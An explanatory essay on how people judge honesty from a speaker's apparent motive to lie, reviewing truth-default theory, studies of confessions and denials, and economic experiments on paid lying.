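# Judging honesty by the speaker's apparent motive to deceive

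## Why people believe by default and what makes them doubt

People generally believe what others tell them, but noticing that the speaker would gain from a lie can make them hesitate. Suppose a woman is looking at a used car. The salesman tells her that it runs beautifully. A passer-by who once owned the same model and has no connection to the dealership tells her the same thing. Both men may seem equally sincere, but most buyers would give more weight to the passer-by because, unlike the salesman, he earns nothing if she believes him.

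Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, and his colleagues call their account of this difference the projected motive model. It holds that people know others lie for reasons. When a listener can see a reason for this speaker to lie on this occasion, the listener starts to consider that he might be lying. When the listener sees no reason, the idea mostly does not come up. The motive is "projected" because the listener attributes it to the speaker, rightly or wrongly. The salesman may draw a flat wage and not care which car she buys, and the passer-by may be the owner's brother-in-law, but her doubt depends on the motives she sees. Levine, Kim and Blair first tested the model in 2010, on confessions and denials.

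### Truth-default theory

The model belongs to a larger account, truth-default theory, which Levine published in 2014 in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* and later expanded into a book, *Duped*. The theory starts from the truth-default, a passive presumption that a message is honest, which lasts until something prompts doubt. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine claims that the thought of disbelieving does not even come to mind, so listeners do not weigh each statement before believing it. He uses himself as the example in *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers. Few readers will have wondered whether he really wrote his book until he raised the matter, and most will then let the thought go, because he has no reason to misrepresent his own ideas.

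Researchers can measure truth bias, a related concept defined as the share of messages people judge honest, whether or not they are. An experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" ends the passive presumption of honesty, but the judge may still show truth bias by answering "honest" most of the time. Levine traces his theory to an early example of this, a 1990 experiment in which he and Steven McCornack deliberately made some participants suspicious. Even the most suspicious group stayed truth-biased. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking. He now considers it adaptive, since most communication is honest and nobody could function while checking all of it.

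Levine arranged the theory as a series of numbered propositions, which Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* set out by topic. Proposition 5 is that people lie for a reason, and ordinary people tell the truth unless it gets in the way of what they want. A car salesman, for example, has no need to lie about a car that runs beautifully, because an honest description will sell it. Proposition 6 is that people know this, so they may suspect deceit when they think a speaker has a good reason for it.

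Proposition 7 concerns triggers, meaning anything that moves a listener from passive belief to suspicion. Levine names five kinds, and motive is only one of them. In the case of the car they might look like this:

- a projected motive: the buyer learns that the salesman works on commission;
- a dishonest-seeming demeanour: he fidgets and will not meet her eye;
- incoherence within the message: he describes a car with one owner, then mentions "the second owner";
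- conflict with what the listener knows: he calls the tyres new and she can see the worn tread;
- a warning from someone else: a friend tells her that this dealer hides accident repairs.

People can therefore strongly doubt a speaker who has no apparent motive to deceive, and when they doubt one who has an obvious motive, the reason may be something else. To measure how much motive affects doubt, researchers have to hold the other four causes constant.

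Propositions 8 and 9 describe two thresholds, one for becoming suspicious and a higher one for concluding that the speaker lied. When triggers are strong enough to cross the lower threshold, the listener stops believing passively and begins to scrutinise the message and look for evidence. Crossing the higher threshold takes evidence. Learning about the commission might lead the buyer to ask for a mechanic's inspection, but it would rarely lead her to call the man a liar. If the inspection settles nothing, she may stay wary or drift back into believing him. An experiment that allows only the answers "truth" and "lie" cannot show this state between belief and disbelief, although much everyday doubt is probably of this kind.

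*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment on whether an apparent motive to lie makes readers doubt written statements about sexual harassment. Some readers received information suggesting that the person making the statement had a motive to lie, others were told that there was no such motive, and a control group received no information about motive. Readers believed the statements less when they were given a motive, but being told there was no motive made no difference, which the experimenters had not expected. This result fits truth-default theory, because readers who already presume honesty learn nothing new from hearing that there is no reason to doubt. It may also be that belief had little room to rise, since most people in the control group already judged all three statements truthful. The motive also made no difference when the statement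 was of high quality, which suggests that good content can outweigh an apparent reason to lie.

Evidence for the default is harder to get, because asking people whether they believe something changes what the researcher wants to observe. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, cites his own earlier work, in which people in typical deception experiments seldom judged honesty unless the experimenter prompted them. If that holds generally, most research on lie detection describes people who are no longer in their default state because an experimenter has prompted them to judge honesty.

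### How well people tell lies from truths

Even when people are asked to judge whether someone is lying, they do badly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or equipment. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and only 47% of the lies. They called roughly 56% of all messages honest, which is a modest truth bias. Results varied little, and fewer than one sample in seven averaged above 60%. Bond and DePaulo still argue that people have some ability, because judges believe truths more often than lies, and this gap, measured against the variation between judges, is larger than the typical effect in social psychology.

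Observers misjudge honesty largely because they rely on demeanour, which is how honest a speaker looks and sounds, as distinct from what the speaker says. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, argues that many people have a demeanour that does not match their honesty. A confident, friendly extrovert may be lying, and an honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. *I Told You So!* reports that a review of 158 supposed cues to deception found nearly three quarters of them unrelated to it. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine explains that people detect lies at a few points above chance because a small minority of people are transparently bad liars.

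However, the 54% figure provides very little evidence about motive, because it measures how well people judge honesty from behaviour and wording when the speaker's incentive is hidden or absent. In a typical experiment of this kind, as Sánchez and colleagues describe it, strangers tell inconsequential truths and lies because the experimenter asked them to. The judge sees no motive to lie, such as a commission to earn or an alibi to protect.

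It also depends on the mixture of messages. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, 343 saw exactly half lies and half truths, a proportion unlike most of ordinary life. (The implications of that even split are one focus of a reanalysis of their data, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025).) Hee Sun Park and Levine worked out in 2001 how the mixture shapes the score:

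accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose a judge with a strong truth bias gets 75% of truths and 35% of lies right, which are hypothetical but plausible figures. When half the messages are true, the judge scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 55%. When nine in ten are true, the same judge scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 71%. The score rises only because the base rate of lying, the share of messages that are lies, falls from 50% to 10%.

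The same arithmetic shows why believing by default can work well. A listener who believed everything would score 90% in the second setting, well ahead of our judge, but would catch no lies. In 1,000 messages of which 900 are true, the judge wrongly doubts 225 truths and correctly spots 35 lies, so only about one accusation in seven is right. With 500 truths and 500 lies, the judge wrongly doubts 125 truths and spots 175 lies, so more than half of the accusations are right. How much suspicion makes sense depends on how common lying is in the setting, and a visible incentive is one of the few clues a listener has for estimating that.

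### How lies come to light outside the laboratory

If demeanour is a poor guide, people must catch lies in some other way. In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Most had learned from a third person, physical evidence or the liar's confession, or because the story conflicted with something they knew. Many found out hours, weeks or months later. Later surveys mostly had similar results. Sánchez and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four studies in which 82% of the indicators people reported were unrelated to the liar's behaviour at the time.

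Sánchez and colleagues then collected reports closer to the event. For ten weeks, 25 students filled in an online form whenever they felt they had caught a lie. They reported 67 lies, and in 41 cases they had no earlier suspicion. The researchers give the example of a man who believes his girlfriend spent the weekend studying until he comes across a photograph of her dancing at a party. Evidence that strong takes a person past both of Levine's thresholds at once. Late discovery is common but not universal, since 43% of the lies came to light within ten minutes.

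People's accounts of how they detect lies depend heavily on how the question is worded. Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, repeated the 2002 survey but asked half of their participants how they had come to *suspect* a lie. About 1% of people describing a discovery cited the speaker's behaviour alone, compared with 43% of those describing a suspicion, although other kinds of evidence combined were still more common. This pattern fits a two-threshold account rather well, in which a nervous manner may raise doubt and a receipt or a confession then confirms the lie. Another replication, Sánchez and Masip's (2020) *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, fits less well. It asked 70 students how they had caught lies in the past, and behavioural cues predominated even in those accounts.

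All of these studies miss lies that were never discovered, because people can report only the ones they found out about. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* cites research in which most everyday deceptions went undiscovered. More importantly for the subject of motive, the surveys leave open how often a projected motive led people to start checking. The researchers sorted answers into categories such as evidence, confession, third-party information and behaviour, and none of the main categories was the speaker's apparent reason to lie. Someone who doubted a claim because the speaker seemed to have a reason to lie, then checked and found a receipt, would probably be counted under evidence.

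### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) dispute the view that people believe by default and doubt only when something prompts them to. They argue that people monitor what others tell them all the time, usually without noticing. They reason that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. They think communication could hardly have stayed worthwhile for listeners unless the capacity to guard against misinformation had evolved alongside the capacity to talk.

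On this view, a listener judges both a speaker's competence, or whether the speaker knows the facts, and their benevolence, which is roughly how much weight they give to the listener's interests against their own. Both vary with topic and occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Her knowledge of prints is the same on both occasions. Similarly, the car salesman very likely knows more about the car than the passer-by does but is still a less reassuring source.

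Sperber and colleagues' sharpest objection to default trust is that it is hard to explain how the default could ever end. If people examine a message only when circumstances call for it, they must already be monitoring for those circumstances, and that monitoring looks like vigilance. Sperber and colleagues also criticize experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose model of belief is one of the sources Levine acknowledges. Gilbert's participants read sentences with invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as though they had accepted each sentence first and needed effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has any reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements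 that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

That result weakens one support of the default without removing the rest. Pantazi et al. point to studies in which people went on believing information even after learning that it was inaccurate. Clare's observation, that people seldom judge honesty unprompted, also looks like a point for Levine, though it is weaker than it seems. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd: pedestrians track one another's paths without thinking about it, and become alert only when somebody lurches towards them. Monitoring of that sort would leave no trace in what people report thinking. The two sides may be closer than their vocabulary suggests. Sperber and colleagues allow that people may lean towards acceptance, and that this would be reasonable given how much communication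 is honest, while Levine's listeners must at least be able to register a trigger. (A third account, Chris Street's adaptive lie detector, treats truth bias as an informed guess that people make when better evidence is missing.)

On both accounts, the buyer should believe the salesman somewhat less because of his incentive. The accounts differ on what happens before she thinks about that incentive. If Levine is right, it has no effect until she notices it, and then it can change her state of mind quite abruptly. If Sperber and colleagues are right, she has been adjusting for his interests since his first sentence, perhaps without being able to say so. A small or half-hidden incentive should therefore distinguish the two views better than an obvious one.

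### Using a motive and being right to use it

Both accounts concern what goes on in the listener. An experimenter can test whether listeners use motive by keeping the words the same, changing what the speaker seems to gain, and seeing whether belief changes. This doesn't show whether motive is diagnostic, meaning more common with lies than with truths, or the reverse. Testing that requires knowing which statements were lies and counting how often a motive accompanied lies and truths. People might rely heavily on a motive that does little to distinguish lies from truths, or overlook one that distinguishes them well.

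If people lie for reasons, as Proposition 5 says, then nearly every lie has a motive, but it is easy to conclude wrongly that nearly everyone with a motive lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that salesmen on commission make 100 claims about their cars, of which 20 are false, while passers-by make 100 claims, of which 2 are false. Knowing about the commission is useful to a buyer, since a salesman's claim is ten times as likely to be false. But it does not help her tell which of the salesmen's claims are false, because the same commission applies to all 100. For that she needs other evidence, such as a mechanic's inspection. If she treats the commission as proof that a claim is false, she will reject 80 true claims to avoid 20 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a bad car would cost her.

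## Confessions are believed and denials are doubted

Anyone accused of wrongdoing has a reason to deny it, guilty or not. If a student accused of cheating says "I didn't do it", her denial is weak evidence that she is innocent, because she would probably say the same if she had cheated. If she says "I did it", she gains nothing obvious and may lose her place at the university. The projected motive model therefore predicts that listeners will doubt many denials, including honest ones, and believe nearly all confessions, including false ones.

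Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair tested this prediction in 2010, in *(In)accuracy at detecting true and false confessions and denials*. They used confessions and denials, so they did not have to tell the judges anything about the speakers' interests. Judges who know that somebody may have cheated can work out why that person would deny it.

### The cheating game

The judges assessed interviews with people who had just played a trivia game for a cash prize. Levine explains in *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection* that each player had a partner who was secretly working with the experimenters, and that every player had an opportunity to cheat. Unlike the speakers in a typical deception experiment, the players chose for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it afterwards, and they had something to lose, since cheating is a punishable offence at a university. The researchers knew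 for certain who had cheated.

Players who had not cheated gave honest denials, and cheaters gave either false denials or true confessions. Innocent players of this game hardly ever confess voluntarily, so the false confessions are probably the least natural part of the material.

The researchers ran three experiments. In one, the same judges assessed all four kinds of message. This makes comparison easy, but a denial may look worse soon after a frank confession. Another experiment removed that contrast by using separate groups of judges for different kinds of message. In the remaining experiment, the judges were professional investigators, who hear confessions and denials at work. Judges believed confessions more readily than denials, whether or not the speaker was telling the truth, and they judged false confessions less accurately than if they had guessed.

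The judges may have scored below chance on false confessions because they believed most confessions, true or false. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they noticed something about false confessions and took it as a sign of honesty. As an invented example, a judge who believes 90% of confessions and 60% of denials, regardless of whether they are true, would judge only 10% of false confessions correctly.

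| Message | Visible motive to lie | Believed | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True confession | No | 90% | 90% |
| False confession | No | 90% | 10% |
| Honest denial | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| False denial | Yes | 60% | 40% |

The more readily this judge believes confessions, the better she does on true ones and the worse on false ones. Her average accuracy over the four rows is 50%, so a researcher who saw only that figure would think she was guessing, although she is following a fairly strict rule.

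The pattern fits the projected motive model, but a judge could produce it without thinking about motive. Someone who assumed that most players had cheated would also believe the confessions and doubt the denials.

### Prison inmates' confessions, judged by students and police

Police officers are the most likely to start from an assumption of guilt. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) compared them with students. The researchers paid male inmates of a Massachusetts prison to give two interviews each. In one, the inmate confessed in detail to the crime he was imprisoned for. In the other, he made up a confession to another inmate's crime after hearing a one- or two-sentence description of it. An interviewer asked him the same ten follow-up questions each time, such as whether anyone had seen him.

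The researchers used these interviews to make a tape of ten men confessing to crimes ranging from car theft to armed robbery, five truthfully and five falsely. They played it to 61 psychology students and 57 police investigators with an average of about eleven years' experience. Some watched the video and others only heard the sound. All knew that some confessions were true and others false, but not how many of each.

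| Judges | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, video | 55.9% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| Students, audio | 70.0% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Police, video | 57.9% | 73.6% | 42.1% |
| Police, audio | 69.7% | 60.7% | 54.5% |

Police who watched the video believed more of the false confessions than of the true ones. Only the students who heard just the audio did reliably better than chance. The police were still more confident than the students, and officers with longer careers or special training in detecting deception tended to accept more false confessions.

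The students' results fit poorly with the projected motive model. They called 54.6% of the confessions true, about the same as the 56% that Bond and DePaulo found for messages of all kinds. If people believe confessions because confessing brings no visible benefit, the students should have believed more of them. But the procedure may have lowered this figure. The researchers had warned the students that some of the statements were false, and asked each time whether the man was guilty or "innocent of it and telling a false story". The inmates also faced no consequences for what they said, so a listener who knew this would have had less reason to think that a guilty man was speaking against his own interests. The tape contained no denials, so the experiment did not test whether the students would have doubted those more.

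The police judged 65.4% of the confessions true, more than the students did. Meissner and Kassin had found in 2002 that police were inclined to judge suspects' denials deceptive. A general tendency to see lies would have led the officers to doubt confessions as well as denials, so Kassin and colleagues conclude that police are biased towards seeing guilt.

A bias towards guilt and the motive people attribute to a speaker both lead them to doubt denials and believe confessions, so we cannot tell from that pattern alone which is at work. Students and police judged the same men making the same statements, and the police believed more of the statements. Motive does not readily explain that difference, because any apparent reason to lie was the same for both groups. But a bias peculiar to police cannot explain why people who were not investigators favoured confessions in Levine, Kim and Blair's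 experiments. Bias and motive probably both play a part, though a milder presumption of guilt among ordinary people would be hard to distinguish from attention to motive.

Kassin and colleagues then repeated the video version with 41 new judges, telling them that exactly half the confessions were false. The police now called 51.5% of them true and the students 49.5%. This suggests that the police in the first experiment relied on expectations from their work, where false confessions are very likely much rarer than one in two. But the result gives little evidence of where those expectations came from. Anybody told that half the statements are false will try to reject about half, whether they previously believed confessions because they presumed guilt or because they saw no motive to lie. Even with the instruction, the police were right only 48.5% of the time, and they remained more confident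 than the students.

### Why an innocent person would confess

In 1989 five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed in lurid detail to raping and beating a jogger in New York's Central Park. They immediately retracted their confessions, saying the police had coerced them, but juries convicted them. Thirteen years later an imprisoned serial rapist confessed that he had attacked her alone, and DNA confirmed it. According to Kassin and colleagues, prosecutors and juries had believed false confessions and rejected true denials. The boys had an obvious motive to retract, since they wanted to go free. Their reason for confessing was harder to see, because four of them confessed on video and the videos didn't show the pressure the police had put on them beforehand.

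If the projected motive model is right, people should become more sceptical of a confession when they can see the pressure on the suspect. Kassin et al. (2025) recommend that police record every interrogation from beginning to end, with the camera at a neutral angle, which would at least make the pressure visible. Some evidence suggests that this may not be enough. In a 1997 mock-jury study by Kassin and Sukel, a confession raised the conviction rate even among jurors who thought it had been coerced and said it had not influenced them. This is one of the harder findings for the model to explain, because these jurors could see a reason for a false confession, although a verdict depends on more than whether the juror believes one statement. Ignorance of the problem seems an unlikely explanation, at least for today's jurors, since respondents to a survey reported in *When innocent confess* said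 that psychologically coercive tactics were more likely to produce false confessions than true ones.

How easily innocent people confess seems to depend heavily on the experiment. Levine reanalyzed data from several versions of the cheating game, with 485 participants in all, to compare styles of questioning, including direct accusation and false claims to have evidence. Honest confessions were frequent, but false ones were not. In one such experiment, from 2013, Levine, Shulman and colleagues found that questions using false evidence yielded 80% confessions and non-accusatory questions 20%, yet none of the confessions was false. A listener is therefore right to believe a confession in this game. Judges who tend to believe confessions make many errors when a researcher shows them a set of false ones, but that tendency would cause almost no errors with the confessions players actually make.

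Other laboratories have obtained false confessions much more easily. In a 1996 experiment, Kassin and Kiechel accused innocent participants of hitting a forbidden key on a computer. False evidence raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%, and some came to believe that they had done it. Those participants weren't lying when they confessed, even though their confessions were false. They could not be completely certain of the facts, because a person can hit a key without noticing. Zulawski, Wicklander and Sturman later tried to replicate the work with a task in which participants could be certain.

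Uncertainty of that kind cannot explain every false confession in the laboratory. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) accused guilty and innocent participants of deliberately breaking an experimental rule, and people should know whether they have done that. Guilty participants confessed more often, but playing down the seriousness of the offence and offering a deal increased confessions from the innocent as well as the guilty. The effect of false evidence varies. The review *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* describes one experiment in which it made no difference to confession rates, and another in which guilty participants confessed more often without it.

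Levine acknowledges that these findings conflict with what truth-default theory would predict, and he suggests that confessions may mark a limit of the theory. He offers three possible explanations. One is demand effects, which occur when participants do what they think the experimenter wants, such as signing the paper in front of them. The others are the participants' goals in the conversation and their motives for deceiving. An innocent person who accepts a deal to get out of the room has a good reason to lie, so her confession would be consistent with the idea that people lie for a reason. But if researchers identify the motive only after someone has confessed falsely, almost any result will fit that idea. To test it, they would need to predict which procedures give innocent people a reason to confess, and then check whether false confessions follow.

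### Forgery disputes in Korea

Lee, Park and Levine (2021), in *Judgments of honest and deceptive communication in art forgery controversies*, later applied the model outside the laboratory in two field studies of what people thought about two Korean artists whose work might have been forged. The artists were probably Lee U-fan and Chun Kyung-ja, who were at the centre of the country's best-known forgery scandals in 2016. Kwon (2016) reports in *Art world embroiled in series of forgery scandals* that Lee U-fan, one of the most expensive living artists in Korea, denied the forgery allegations even though the National Forensic Service had found the paintings to be counterfeit. Chun, by contrast, had long insisted that a painting attributed to her, *Beautiful Woman*, was not hers.

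An artist in Lee's position has an easily imagined motive, since news of forgeries could frighten off buyers. It is less obvious what an artist would gain by disowning a painting that others call genuine, though a motive is possible. Lee and colleagues expected the motives people perceived to affect whether they thought the artist honest, and the results of both studies were consistent with that. The researchers also looked at internal attributions, which explain what someone says by their character instead of their circumstances. People may use these more often to explain honesty than deception. That fits the model rather well, since people who think an artist is lying will look for what the artist gains by it, but they don't need such a reason to explain honesty.

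These were real public disputes with consequences for the people involved, and they took place outside the American universities where researchers have done much of this work. But the studies cannot show how accurately people judged honesty by motive, because people still disagreed about which paintings were genuine. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a person who already believes that an artist is lying will probably find a motive. To rule this out, researchers would have to decide at random who learns of a motive, which they can hardly do when a scandal is already in the newspapers.

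### Content and rarity as rival explanations

Confessions and denials differ in more than motive, and listeners may believe a confession simply because it sounds like a memory. Ali and Levine (2008), in *The language of truthful and deceptive denials and confessions*, analysed transcripts from a cheating experiment and found that denials had shorter sentences, more negations and fewer past-tense verbs than confessions. One would expect this, because a person who confesses has events to describe, while a person who did nothing has little to add after saying so.

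Even false confessions in criminal cases can contain accurate details that were never made public. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) cite an analysis of the first 38 DNA exonerations involving false confessions, which found such details in 36 of the statements. One innocent man, Barry Laughman of Pennsylvania, described the exact position of the victim's body and how she had suffocated. Kassin and colleagues explain that suspects can pick up these details second-hand, and that interrogators may shape and rehearse the story with them for hours. A juror who doesn't know this has good reason to find a detailed confession convincing, whatever she thinks about the suspect's motive.

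People may also believe confessions because they think false ones are rare. Nobody knows what share of confessions are false. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* summarises surveys in which 1.2% to 13.8% of people in community samples, and 6% to 24% of people whom the police had questioned repeatedly, said they had at some time confessed falsely. The share of confessions that are false could be quite different from these shares of people. If it were, hypothetically, 5%, a listener who believed every confession would be right 95% of the time without considering motive. Rarity and motive are not wholly separate explanations, though. False confessions may be rare because people seldom have a reason to make them, so a listener who has learned that they are rare may be relying on motive indirectly.

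Levine, Kim and Blair's experiments cannot separate these explanations because a confession differs from a denial in motive, content and rarity. Using separate groups of judges or recruiting professionals does not solve this problem. Separating the explanations requires an experiment that keeps the statement the same and changes only the motive.

The experiment on harassment statements in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* comes close to separating motive from content. Some readers were told that the accused colleague had recently won a promotion over the woman and that the two had quarrelled, which gave her an apparent motive to lie. For the weaker statements, this information reduced the share of readers who believed her from about 80% to 50%. Both groups read identical statements, so neither content nor the rarity of that kind of statement can explain the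 drop. But the information also included the colleague's denial and a witness's account of the quarrel, so some of the doubt may have come from hearing the other side. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) separated motive from content by giving speakers incentives to praise or criticise a school course, so that lies and truths made the same kinds of claim.

Neither experiment used confessions. A direct test would play the same recorded confession to two groups of judges and tell only one group that the only other suspect was the speaker's brother. If that group believed the speaker less, his words could not explain the difference, because both groups heard the same recording.

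## How often people lie when they have a reason

Listeners who doubt denials and believe confessions may be treating a visible motive as evidence of lying. Whether they are right to do so depends on how often people lie when they have a reason to and how often they lie without one.

In 2010, Levine, Kim and Hamel's *People Lie for a Reason* estimated how often people deceive with and without a motive. In the first experiment, 66 participants chose between honest and deceptive messages in situations that differed in whether the truth would cause trouble. An invented example is a friend asking what you thought of her cooking, when you either loved it or hated it. In the second, participants wrote their own replies, which the researchers coded for deception. In the third, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money, and an interviewer then questioned them about cheating. People were honest 98.5%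 to 100% of the time when honesty got them what they wanted, but deceived 60.0% to 64.3% of the time when the truth was a problem.

In the first two experiments, people picked a message for an imagined situation with nothing at stake, so their choices may not show what they would really do. The third used real money, but the people with something to hide had it because they had cheated, and cheats may be more willing to lie than other people. The rates of lying were so similar across the three experiments that neither problem seems to have mattered much. More than a third of people told the truth even when it went against them.

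Levine, Kim and Hamel also conclude that people usually have the same goals when they lie as when they tell the truth. A player who says "I didn't cheat" wants to stay out of trouble, whether or not the statement is true.

Motive is excellent evidence of lying if having a motive means that telling the truth would keep the speaker from getting what he wants, because hardly anyone in these experiments lied without such a motive. But an interviewer who doesn't know whether a player cheated can't tell whether he has one. She knows only that he would benefit if she believed him, which is true of every player she questions.

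Some reasons for lying are hard for a listener to see. For *Toward a Pan-cultural Typology of Deception Motives*, Levine, Vaqas Ali and colleagues (2016) asked 448 people from Egypt, Guatemala, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States to describe a lie they had either told or been told. The reasons included covering up a misdeed and seeking an advantage, but also politeness, protecting someone else, avoiding people and being funny. A listener who considers only what the speaker stands to gain would miss several of these.

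### Experiments in which lying pays

Economists have mostly studied lying through experiments in which people can earn money by lying. In a game Uri Gneezy published in 2005, a sender knows how each of two options would divide some money between her and an anonymous receiver. She tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option will earn him more, and he then picks one. The option that is better for him is always worse for her, so she has a reason to lie. Gneezy varied how much a successful lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver. He also had other participants choose between the same divisions directly, to see how many would take the option that paid them more if they didn't have to lie to get it.

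| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Lied to get it | Took it when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Far fewer people would lie for the money than would take it outright, and even with $10 at stake nearly half of the senders told the truth. The sender gains the same dollar in the first two rows, but lying fell by about half when the lie would cost the receiver more. A listener therefore needs to consider the speaker's benevolence as well as the incentive, and benevolence is usually harder to see.

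The receivers did not know the amounts, so they could not tell that the sender's interests were opposed to theirs, and 78% of them followed the message. Truth-default theory would predict this, but the receivers had no other information, so they had little reason to ignore the message. The table shows how often senders sent false messages, which isn't quite the same as how often they tried to deceive. A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she recommends can mislead him by telling the truth.

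Gneezy could see which senders lied, and they may have behaved better for that reason. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008; published in a journal in 2013 as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi) devised a method that avoids this problem. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five earned that number of Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a fair die shows each number about 17% of the time, so the researchers could estimate how much the group lied overall.

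Only about 6% of participants reported a six. If the people who rolled a six were typical of all participants, 39% of participants were fully honest. About 35% reported a five, and the researchers estimated from this that about 20% lied as much as they could. Many others lied only partly, for example by reporting a four when a five would have earned them more.

Knowing the speaker's motive helps a listener in this game because only some reports pay. A reported six is almost certainly true, since nobody gains by reporting it. By these figures, about 35 of 100 players would report a five, but only about 17 would have rolled one. Roughly half of the reported fives would therefore be lies, and a listener who rejected every five would be wrong about half the time.

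Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond pooled 90 studies of this general kind, with 44,390 participants, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That figure is not the share of people who were honest, since someone who rolls a one and reports a three has lied but still given up part of the possible gain.

Shalvi, Emma Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, cite an experiment in which a significant fraction of participants would not tell a single lie for €150. They think an important reason is that people want to keep seeing themselves as moral, which would explain why an excuse makes lying easier. In one die-roll experiment where only the first roll counted, participants who rolled three times lied more than those who rolled once. Reporting a higher number they had seen may have felt less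 like making one up, although online versions of the experiment have had mixed results. People also lie more when somebody else benefits, which a listener looking for selfish motives would not expect.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who acted alone and could not be caught, as Shalvi and colleagues point out. Suspects and car salesmen usually run some risk of being caught and don't know how large it is. That risk should discourage lying, but they may also have far more to lose by telling the truth than a student reporting a die roll. The laboratory rates are therefore a poor basis for guessing how often suspects or salesmen lie.

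### Larger incentives and the risk of exposure

The senders in Gneezy's game lied more for larger rewards, but Abeler and his co-authors found that the size of the payment made little difference to what people reported. To explain this, Kajackaite and Gneezy suggested in *Incentives and cheating* (2017) that people worry about exposure even when they roll a die in private, perhaps because somebody might still see the roll.

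Researchers compared an ordinary die-roll game with a "mind game" designed to remove the worry of being caught lying. In the mind game, a participant thinks of a number, then rolls the die and reports whether the two match. The number exists only in her head, so nobody can prove that she lied. Larger payments increased lying in the mind game but not in the ordinary one.

If this explanation is right, a large incentive should make a listener more suspicious of claims that can't be checked than of claims that can. Nobody can check what an employee intended when he sent an email, so a large bonus that depends on his answer is a good reason to doubt it. A car seller knows that a buyer can check the service history, so a high price may tempt the seller less to lie about it.

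*Dishonesty under scrutiny* (Van de Ven and Villeval, 2015), by contrast, found no effect of exposure. It added an observer, whose interests matched the sender's, to Gneezy's sender-receiver game. Senders lied about as often when the observer learned who they were, and also when the observer could reveal their lies to the receiver. The two results may be compatible. The experimenter could already see every message in this game, so an observer added only a little exposure, while the mind game removed it altogether. People may care much more about whether anyone could find out than about how many people could.

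People also differ in how readily they lie for the same reward. Levine argues that most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most lies. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, studied opportunity and personality together. They gave 114 students number puzzles and offered 25 cents for each one solved. Half the students shredded their worksheets before reporting a score, so they could exaggerate safely, and the others handed theirs in.

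The students with shredders claimed to have solved 2.65 puzzles on average, while those who handed in their worksheets had solved 1.80. That difference probably overstates the cheating, because the second group also claimed more than they had solved, 2.30 on average. The difference between the two groups' claims could be due to chance. Personality was also related to the scores, but differently in each group. This is modest evidence, although Markowitz and Levine report support for their results in data from a further 5,757 people. If it holds up, a listener who knows the incentive but not the speaker lacks much of the information she needs to judge honesty.

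### Expecting the truth to persuade

Some people may pass up a profitable lie because they think the truth will be more convincing. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, described three everyday exchanges to 1,011 Americans. In one, a man selling his car tells the buyer that his dog has never been in it. Participants thought the buyer would be more likely to believe this statement if it was true, even though the man says the same words either way. The difference between true and false statements ranged from 19 to 26 percentage points across the three exchanges.

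To test such beliefs, the researchers had 100 students each record two short videos, one about a real news story and one about a story the student had made up. A student earned $10 if a viewer took the video for real news. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers actually believed 56% and 52%. The viewers knew about the payment, but this couldn't help them tell the videos apart because students earned the same $10 for being believed whether or not the story was true.

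In a further experiment, 276 students chose which kind of video to record. Some earned money only if a viewer believed them, and the rest earned it either way. The table shows how many chose to lie.

| | Truth and lie pay the same | Lie pays double |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer must believe the video | 6% | 33% |
| Viewer's belief doesn't matter | 10% | 81% |

Most students lied when lying paid double and they didn't have to persuade anyone. When they had to persuade someone, most told the truth, even though lying still paid double. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia take this as evidence that people stay honest partly because they overestimate how persuasive the truth is.

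I doubt that this belief explains the whole difference.

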